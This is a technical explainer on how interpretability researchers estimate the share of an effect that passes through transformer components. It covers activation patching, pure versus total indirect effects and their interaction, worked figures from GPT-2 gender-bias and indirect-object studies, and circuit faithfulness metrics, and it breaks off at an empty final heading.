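# Mediated Fractions in Transformers: How They Are Estimated, Tested Against Null Baselines, and Interpreted

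## What it means for part of a transformer to mediate an effect

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how these networks produce their outputs, often trace a behaviour to an internal component and quantify its role, reporting, for example, that the component mediates 40% of the effect of changing a word in the prompt. A component mediates an effect if it lies on the effect's causal path. In this example, the new word changes the component, which in turn changes the output, and the percentage is the share of the total change in output that occurs through this path. The idea comes from medical statistics. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in the 2019 model family GPT-2.

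### The parts of the network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Every later computation at that token's position adds its result to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

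The additions come layer by layer. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), describes a typical layer as an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in small GPT-2. Each head computes weights that sum to one and determine how much it copies from each token to the current one. The MLP takes the vector at a single position, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back. The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of such a vector.

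After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities such that the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

### A pair of prompts and a total effect

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model in the worked example of Vig and colleagues puts 3.1% on "he" and 22.4% on "she", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair: they differ in the feature under study and ideally in nothing else. The change in output from one to the other is the total effect. Vig and colleagues express it as a proportional change,

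total effect = (ratio under the edited prompt ÷ ratio under the original prompt) − 1,

which here gives 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They chose the proportional form because the raw ratio varies so much from sentence to sentence.

The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can explain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that carry the language of the prompt, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. The experiment cannot detect parts that respond identically to both prompts, even if the model depends on them heavily. In the nurse pair, "man" differs from "nurse" in gender but also in not being an occupation, so some of the 92.6 could come from that second difference.

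To study neurons, Vig and colleagues used their Professions set, which combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to give 2,873 prompts. For stereotypically male occupations, the edit put in "woman". To study attention heads, they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. One is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the measure compares the continuation "was screaming" (which makes "she" the farmer) with "was caring" (which makes her the nurse). The edit changes "she" to "he". The table below gives the average total effects, with an untrained network in the last row.

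| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6 × 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 × 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 xl | 48 × 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 12 × 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

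### Switching one part and leaving the rest

A total effect involves the whole network. To find the share that passes through one part, the mediator, researchers change only that part's activation. This technique, activation patching, takes two prompts and three runs of the model. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it for readers outside the field. In the nurse example, the first run uses "The man said that" and saves the chosen activation. The second uses "The nurse said that" and records the ordinary output. The third uses "The nurse said that" again, but overwrites the chosen activation with the saved value. The model then recomputes everything downstream, and the researcher measures how far the output has moved from the second run's. Researchers also call this technique interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis.

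The change in the ratio in the third run is an indirect effect. Vig and colleagues compute it with the same formula as the total effect, but use the patched ratio in place of the ratio under the edited prompt. If patching some neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1, roughly 1% of the total effect. They define the direct effect by doing the reverse, running the model on "The man said that" while holding the mediator at its value from the nurse prompt.

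Almost anything inside the model can serve as a mediator. Heimersheim and Nanda list the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP, the output of a head, and single neurons. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of the occupation word. For heads, they overwrote the attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, a narrower intervention than replacing the head's whole output.

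A patched activation also reflects the computation of all the layers before it. Patching in an activation saved at layer 8 under the edited prompt can therefore reproduce a behaviour that earlier components mostly produced. The score applies to the whole route through that point, so two components on the same route can both score highly, and the percentages for different components need not add up to 100.

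### What the 2020 study found

In small GPT-2 on Winobias, a few attention heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues added heads to the patched set one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six were in layers 4 and 5.

The 10 heads were compared with the effect of all the heads together, so this result doesn't show that 10 heads explain the bias. That joint effect is smaller than the total effect because the intervention switches the attention weights but leaves the pronoun in the prompt unchanged. In every GPT-2 model except the distilled one, the heads together did account for more than half of the total effect. Many of the other heads also had effects in the opposite direction, so a subset that omits them can match the full joint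 effect even though the omitted heads are far from inactive.

Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. For neurons, this joint effect equals the total effect by construction, because replacing every activation at the occupation word, embeddings included, amounts to replacing the word. Individual neurons had tiny effects, which in small GPT-2 summed to 4.0, against 112.3 when all the neurons were patched at once. Vig and colleagues attribute the gap to synergy between neurons, but some of it may come from the scale. Changes in a ratio multiply, so a hundred independent 5% increases sum to only 5 but jointly raise the ratio about 131-fold. For heads, the summed and joint effects were within 0.7% to 11.3% of each other, but the total effects on Winobias are also far smaller.

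The direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect. This is always true in a linear model, but GPT-2 is highly nonlinear, and Vig and colleagues called the result "surprising" in the conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. The effects sum to the total if switching the mediator has the same effect whichever of the two prompts the model is running on, meaning that the mediator doesn't interact with the rest of the model. They checked this for each head and example on Winobias by plotting the effect of the switch under one prompt against its effect under the other. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78, so additivity held well on average but less well in single cases. I would not expect it to carry over automatically to other settings.

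 Nothing in the architecture guarantees it, least of all for prompts like the nurse pair, where the ratio changes more than ninetyfold.

The same concentration in a few heads appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text left to right. In BERT-large, which fills in masked words, whether it appeared depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations. GPT-2 is very small by present standards, and its bias figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the procedure has remained influential. Mueller and colleagues credit the study with popularising causal methods in interpretability and encouraging the later work that ties behaviours to specific components.

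### From patients to prompts

Epidemiologists had worked on the same problem long before. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that randomising an exposure is not enough to separate its direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable without special assumptions. If the exposure and the intermediate interact to cause disease, even a trial that also randomises a treatment blocking the intermediate cannot separate the two effects.

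Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the general definitions that Vig and colleagues adopted. His example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the indirect effect for one patient, Pearl withholds the drug and gives the patient exactly as much aspirin as he would have taken if he had received the drug. The definition is clear, but a doctor can rarely carry it out, because learning how much aspirin the patient would take on the drug requires giving him the drug, and he is then no longer untreated.

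Medical researchers therefore estimate averages over populations, which requires assumptions. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* lists four. The first three are that there is no unmeasured common cause of exposure and outcome, of mediator and outcome, or of exposure and mediator. The fourth is that the exposure does not affect any common cause of mediator and outcome. This last condition fails easily. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, which analyses bystander CPR, uses the return of circulation before hospital as its mediator. The patient's initial heart rhythm violates the condition because it is recorded after compressions begin, and they may have changed it. According to *Mediated probabilities of causation*, even a randomised experiment cannot enforce a related assumption, that the values the mediator could take are independent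 of the outcomes the patient could have.

Most of this difficulty disappears in a neural network. The researcher chooses the prompt and sets the mediator directly, so no hidden common cause can explain the result. The researcher can also run the same prompt through the same weights any number of times. The third run of a patching experiment uses the untreated prompt with the mediator set to its treated value, a combination that Pearl's doctor could never observe in a patient. The indirect effect can therefore be computed for each prompt instead of inferred from other cases. A researcher who only measures the mediator, without setting it, still needs the earlier assumptions.

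Patching describes the model's behaviour only on the chosen distribution of prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. The patched run also combines activations from two different sentences, a state the model might never reach by itself.

### What a reported percentage leaves open

Even an exactly computed percentage is hard to interpret unless readers know which effect it is a percentage of. The 10 heads reached 100% of the joint effect of the heads but a smaller share of the total effect. The total effect is itself an average and can cover very different cases. In small GPT-2, it was 129.4 for stereotypically female occupations and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones.

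Interpreting a part's score also requires knowing what an irrelevant part would have scored. Vig and colleagues partly addressed this with an untrained copy of small GPT-2. On the Professions prompts, its total effect was 0.12, against 112.28 after training, and the effects of its heads were not concentrated in the middle layers. Both the bias and the pattern therefore come from training, not from the architecture alone. The Winobias comparison is weaker, because the untrained network scored 0.07, more than half the distilled model's 0.12. Filtering may explain part of this. The reported Winobias figures exclude examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones, which would produce a positive average even from pure noise. Without the filter, the distilled model's figure drops from 0.118 to 0.012.

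Testing an untrained network also doesn't reveal how much of an effect an arbitrary head in the trained network would mediate. A head that mediates 5% of an effect is unusual if most heads in the trained model mediate 0.1%, but the 5% is no evidence that the head has anything to do with gender if heads with no connection to gender routinely reach that level.

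## Two ways to measure the effect that passes through a component

The third run of a patching experiment can start from either prompt. In the nurse example, it started from the nurse prompt. Vig and colleagues measured the direct effect with the reverse run, which starts from the man prompt. The reverse run also gives a second indirect effect, which researchers divide by the same total effect. The resulting percentage can be far from the first one, because a component's influence on the output often depends on the state of the rest of the network.

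### Four runs of the model

The model shows the behaviour on one prompt of the pair, which researchers usually call the clean prompt (a). They call the other the corrupted prompt (a'). M(a) and M(a') are the mediator's values on the two prompts, and Y is the output measure, often the logit of a right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Four runs are enough to compute every effect.

| Run | Prompt | Mediator's value | Output |
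|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | M(a) | Y(a) |
| Corrupted | a' | M(a') | Y(a') |
| Denoising | a' | M(a) | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Noising | a | M(a') | Y(a, M(a')) |

The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a'). Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores only the mediator to its clean value. The gain in output is the pure indirect effect:

pure indirect effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

Noising starts from the clean prompt and gives only the mediator its corrupted value. The loss in output is the total indirect effect:

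total indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the component is necessary to maintain that behaviour. They stress that neither result implies the other.

The noising run also yields a direct effect. Everything except the mediator has its clean input in that run, so any difference between its output and the corrupted output must have come by other routes:

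pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

The total indirect effect and the pure direct effect always sum to the total effect, because Y(a, M(a')) cancels. The pure indirect effect and the pure direct effect usually do not. The missing amount is the interaction:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

Regrouping the terms makes its meaning clearer. Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) is the effect of switching the mediator while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt. Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') is the effect of the same switch while the rest processes the corrupted prompt. The interaction is the difference between them, so

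total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

Epidemiologists use the same expression for what they call mediated interaction, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*.

Which effect is called "pure" depends on which prompt is labelled "clean" and which "corrupted". Swapping the labels turns the denoising run into the noising run and swaps the two mediated fractions, but it doesn't change the interaction. The choice of labels is natural when the model shows the behaviour on only one of the prompts. For the nurse and man prompts, either labelling would work.

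### Three toy cases

Small numbers show how far apart the two fractions can be. The outputs below are in the same order as the runs above.

| Case | Outputs | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Fraction by denoising | Fraction by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cooperation | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| Backup route | 4, 0, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 100% | 0% |
| Useless alone | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

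If the output is 4 when the mediator and the rest of the model are both clean, 0 when both are corrupted, and 1 when only one of them is clean, then restoring the mediator in the corrupted run (denoising) raises the output from 0 to 1, a quarter of the total effect. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowers the output from 4 to 1, three quarters of the total effect. Both figures are correct. They differ because half of the total effect appears only when the mediator and the rest of the model are both clean, and noising includes that half in the mediator's effect while denoising excludes it.

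When the model has a backup route, the mediator and the rest of the model can each restore the full output without the other. A researcher would therefore report that the component mediates 0% of the effect after running only the noising experiment, but 100% after running only the denoising experiment.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical counterpart to the last case, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins affect the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects (in Pearl's sense) are both zero even though the treatment works.

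Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extreme cases as logic gates. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, noising detects each one and denoising detects neither. If either one is enough, the results are reversed. They also give a longer example, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved value already reflects both clean words and the head's output.

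### One name for both quantities

Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the input at its baseline and gives the mediator its treated value, which makes it the pure indirect effect. Many later papers use the name for a second quantity, which includes the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces this usage to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who took the term "pure indirect effect" from Robins and Greenland and kept "natural indirect effect" for the second quantity. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* follows his convention. Calling the second quantity the "total indirect effect", as in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of VanderWeele's book on the subject, avoids the ambiguity.

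Interpretability researchers inherited both meanings of "natural indirect effect." The 2020 gender-bias study kept the original prompt and switched the mediator, so its indirect effects are pure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that noising has since become the default way to measure a component's importance, and they use "natural indirect effect" for what it measures. A "natural indirect effect of 40%" can therefore refer to different experiments in different papers.

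Some papers leave out the interaction altogether. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, study racial bias in TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table. They pair each real record x with a counterfactual record x' in which the person's race differs, and they measure the predicted probability P, for example that a child has a urinary tract infection. In simplified notation, their formulas for one layer are

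total effect = P(x') − P(x)

direct effect = P(x', layer at its value on x) − P(x)

indirect effect = P(x, layer at its value on x') − P(x)

Both component effects start from the same baseline, P(x), so their sum is the total effect minus the interaction. For the outputs in the partial-cooperation case, with x as the input that gives 0, the formulas would give 1 and 1, while the total effect is 4. In the backup case they would give 4 and 4, which add up to twice the total effect. Each formula is a legitimate definition, but Anderson and colleagues present the pair as a decomposition of the total effect, which requires the interaction term as well.

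The omission affects how to read their results. They added a vector to one layer's activations to reduce the influence of race. This significantly lowered the total effect in seven of eight settings, and they report that the reductions were concentrated in the direct effect. But a change in the interaction would alter the total without appearing in either the direct or the indirect effect. They could have computed the interaction without further runs, since their formulas already use all four runs it requires. Another option is to choose effects measured from opposite starting points, such as the total indirect effect and the pure direct effect, which sum to the total by construction.

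### Why every component has a bypass

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the design of a transformer gives little reason to expect most components to act independently of their surroundings, so the interaction may not be negligible. A head in layer 8 adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers past the head and receives the outputs of the other heads in layer 8. These other contributions form the head's bypass. An MLP's bypass is the stream to which it adds its output. Patching changes the component's contribution but leaves the bypass as it was on the original prompt, and later layers receive only the sum of the two.

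In causal inference, a variable that feeds both the path under study and a route around it is called a "recanting witness". Such a variable can make the effect along the path impossible to recover from ordinary experiments. Neural networks are easier to study because a researcher can run all four combinations of original and changed inputs for the component and the rest of the network. The component's measured effect still depends on which combinations the researcher compares.

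The size of the interaction depends on distance and curvature. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, δB the change in its bypass, and z' the residual stream on the corrupted prompt. If Ψ is the function that the later layers compute from the stream, the four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram:

interaction = Ψ(z' + δM + δB) − Ψ(z' + δM) − Ψ(z' + δB) + Ψ(z')

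If Ψ is linear apart from a constant, everything cancels. Otherwise the expression is a second difference, and integrating twice turns it into δMᵀ H δB, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ averaged over the parallelogram. This gives the bound

|interaction| ≤ length of δM × length of δB × greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram

The interaction must therefore be small if the change of prompt barely moves the component or its bypass, or if the later layers are close to linear between the four points. A long distance makes a large interaction possible but doesn't guarantee one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

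They use the bound to explain the near-additivity that surprised Vig and colleagues in 2020. On Winobias, the edit only replaced "she" with "he", which presumably changed the activations very little.

The bound also matters for the benchmarks that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. It stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. As a result, a component and its bypass usually have independent effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs from the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method can therefore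 perform well on these models without being tested on the interactions that make noising and denoising give different results in a trained network.

### The indirect-object task and its backup heads

To study interaction in a trained language model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose a task for which other researchers had already mapped the model's components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Their main measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their comparison prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

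The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and previous-token heads provide part of the induction heads' input. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10, steering their attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads counteract them by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

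Since each type of head had several copies, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages from the unrelated-name prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout "backup name movers", although only four of these closely resemble the originals. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, had made the model robust to such losses, but did not test this.

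This compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups restore about 70% of what a disabled component contributed. Noising that component would then show about 30% of its contribution.

### What the two measures give for the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained an ordinary prompt and a corrupted one with three unrelated names. They inserted activations from the paired prompt instead of averages, because an average isn't the mediator's value on any actual input, so it doesn't define a pure indirect effect. The table lists six of the heads, with effects in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

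| Head | Role | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Rank by pure | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
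| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing L9H9 from a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294. The corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference between those names should average close to zero on them, which puts the total effect near 3.6. On this rough estimate, L9H9 mediates about 70% of the effect by denoising and 8% by noising. Noising gives L9H6 a negative score, which would suggest that the head harms the task, even though it copies the correct name.

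L5H5 and L8H6 have the opposite profile. As in the Nobel Peace example, but now in a real model, they matter a great deal in a clean run and almost not at all when restored alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the duplicate-detecting heads to work on. The structure of the task suggests another reason. Even if L5H5 signals a repetition, the name movers in a corrupted run can only copy the names in that prompt, so they cannot favour "Mary" over "John". The saved output of L9H9, by contrast, already contains "Mary".

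These are averages, and the effects vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs is larger than its mean.

### Agreement depends on the prompts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings of heads across several tasks and models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

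| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | First year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
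| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | First year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. That fits most rows. But in the greater-than task, where the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year, the two prompts differ by only two digits, so the number of changed words is a poor guide. The bound concerns distances between activations, which a researcher has to measure.

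A low rank correlation doesn't by itself show that the important heads change rank, because it counts every head equally and the order of the many heads with effects near zero may be mostly noise. For the indirect-object task, however, the individual scores clearly show this, since the head ranked first by total indirect effect is 133rd by pure indirect effect.

Making the original and corrupted prompts more similar makes the two measures agree, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, both prompts repeat a name, so duplicate detection no longer distinguishes them. When heads are ranked by total indirect effect on these prompts, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

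### Why the fractions do not add up

Researchers often score components one at a time and then treat the best scorers as a group. The gate examples show why the group's effect can't be read off from the individual scores. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising gives each of them 100%, and the scores sum to 200%. If either is enough, each scores 0%, yet removing both destroys the behaviour. For two components patched together by noising,

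joint effect = total indirect effect of A + total indirect effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

The cross-interaction is the amount by which A's effect changes when B is disabled, which equals the amount by which B's effect changes when A is disabled. With more than two components, the sum has an additional term for every subset of two or more, or about 67 million terms for 26 heads.

In the greater-than task, for example, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small with an average lowered the output measure by 0.374, and doing the same in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is replaced, so adding their individual scores understates their combined effect.

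The published pure indirect effects of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit sum to 3.51, and their individual interactions sum to 2.15, so their total indirect effects sum to 5.66. Patching all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the cross-interactions among them are about −0.91.

A larger set can even have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, less than the 4.75 for the circuit alone. The effect of patching all heads was also smaller in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44. As fractions of the effect of all heads, the circuit accounts for 129%, the remaining heads for 39%, and a cross-interaction for −68%, which brings the sum to 100%. The remaining heads raise the logit difference while the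 circuit works, but once it is disabled they shift the output towards the wrong name, so patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

Non-additivity also occurs outside this circuit. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compares the total effect with the sum of single-component effects in transformers trained on gene-activity data from individual cells. After allowing for sampling error, a gap remained in 10 of 16 pairs of runs, and the median lower bound on its size was 72.5% of the total effect. Interaction may not account for the whole gap, since a gap can also arise if the patched components miss some routes to the output.

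Some search procedures that use less compute assume additivity, meaning that a group's effect is approximately the sum of its members' effects. *AtP* (2024) describes methods that explicitly make this assumption to infer each component's score from the results of patching random groups. When interactions between components are large, the inferred scores depend on which groups the researcher sampled.

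Rescaling the scores so that they sum to 100% doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* criticises an earlier medical method for dividing each path's effect by the sum of the path effects. That sum is generally not the total effect, so the resulting proportions were not shares of the total effect.

Other methods define contributions so that they add up to the total effect. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network that computes u + v − uv from inputs u and v. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Removing either input changes nothing, so the two removal effects sum to 0. Keeping only one input also gives an output of 1, so the effects of keeping each input alone sum to 2. The paper's method moves the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values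 and accumulates the gradient along each path through the network. The contributions then always sum to the change in output. In this example, the paths from each input contribute a total of one half, which amounts to splitting the interaction equally. However, an input's score of 50% doesn't show that the network would produce the same output without it.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Ranking components on the pure indirect effect alone might avoid these complications, but the resulting circuit would keep the heads that write the answer and lose most of those that determine which name to write. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the 26 heads with the highest total indirect effect include all nine of the heads that determine the name, which are the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The 26 heads with the highest pure indirect effect include only one of the nine, L5H5,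 which ranks 19th.

Ranking by total indirect effect fails on different heads. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th, and L9H9 falls from 1st to 12th. Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues found its backup heads only after knocking out the name movers as a group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose reporting and interpreting the interaction. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who objected in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to the habit of treating it as a statistical nuisance. That paper illustrates mediated interaction with acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus. The inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. It illustrates pure mediation with radiation, which permanently damages the gonads and causes infertility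 even after the exposure has ended. A doctor who knows which case applies can tell whether removing the exposure would still help.

In the indirect-object circuit, the sign of a head's interaction largely follows the role that Wang and colleagues assigned to it. Name movers and most of their backups have negative interactions because the rest of the model compensates for their loss. Heads that detect the repeated name and pass that information on have positive interactions and pure effects close to zero, because they work only through other heads. The two negative name movers have harmful pure effects and positive interactions.

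The score for a single head is still ambiguous, and choosing backups by the sign of the interaction would have picked several wrong heads. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers, but their effects barely change when all three name movers are disabled. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, although its own interaction is only −0.07, and L11H2 switches from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

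Positive interactions are also ambiguous, because the induction heads and the negative name movers both have them but relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Disabling the S-inhibition head L8H6 reduces an induction head's contribution to the right answer and halves the harm done by the negative name movers. Only measurements on pairs of heads show this difference.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that single-head interactions cannot replace a search over combinations, though they may help narrow it. They could check their interpretations because the heads in this circuit fall into distinct groups whose functions were already known. Researchers lack this knowledge for most of the behaviours they now study in larger models. Interactions also become hard to interpret when a function is spread thinly across many components, because they then mix several relationships.

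## From an effect to a percentage

A mediated fraction is an indirect effect divided by the total effect, so every mediator has one for denoising and one for noising. Researchers compute several other percentages from similar runs, often under overlapping names. Some are algebraically identical to one of the two fractions, while others have a different maximum or need a different experiment.

### The ratios in use

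In the notation of the four runs, the two fractions are

denoising fraction = (Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')) ÷ (Y(a) − Y(a'))

noising fraction = (Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))) ÷ (Y(a) − Y(a'))

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compare patching procedures on several tasks. They subtract the corrupted run's logit difference from the patched run's, then divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This "normalised recovery" is the denoising fraction. It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch restores the clean output. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, uses the same formula under the name "fraction-of-swing recovery".

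Other researchers measure the direct effect and report one minus its share of the total effect. With the pure direct effect, this equals the noising fraction, because the pure direct and total indirect effects always sum to the total. A second direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)), keeps the mediator at its clean value while the prompt changes, and using it gives the denoising fraction. In the partial-cooperation case, where the outputs were 4, 0, 1 and 1, the two direct effects are 1 and 3, so the reported fraction can be 75% or 25%.

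Circuit faithfulness requires another kind of run. Researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the definition

faithfulness = (circuit output − floor) ÷ (full output − floor)

where the floor is the output after replacing all attention heads and MLP neurons with their average activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead follow Wang and colleagues and divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a floor. If the full model scores 4, the floor is 1 and the circuit scores 3, the first formula gives 67% and the second 75%.

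The floor should also be computed with the same components left intact as in the circuit test. The arithmetic study left the attention heads and the MLPs of the first 16 layers intact when it tested a circuit, but replaced them when it computed the floor, so even a circuit with no neurons could score above zero.

"Faithfulness" has other meanings too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the plain drop in output from patching the components outside the circuit, so 0 is a perfect score. *Reason to Rote* (2025) uses it for normalised recovery, with a floor obtained by replacing all the MLP activations.

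A circuit's faithfulness can be far from its mediated fraction. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit had a noising fraction of 129%, relative to the effect of all heads. The heads outside the circuit accounted for 39%, so the circuit's normalised faithfulness is 100% − 39%, or 61%.

### Scores from swaps in both directions

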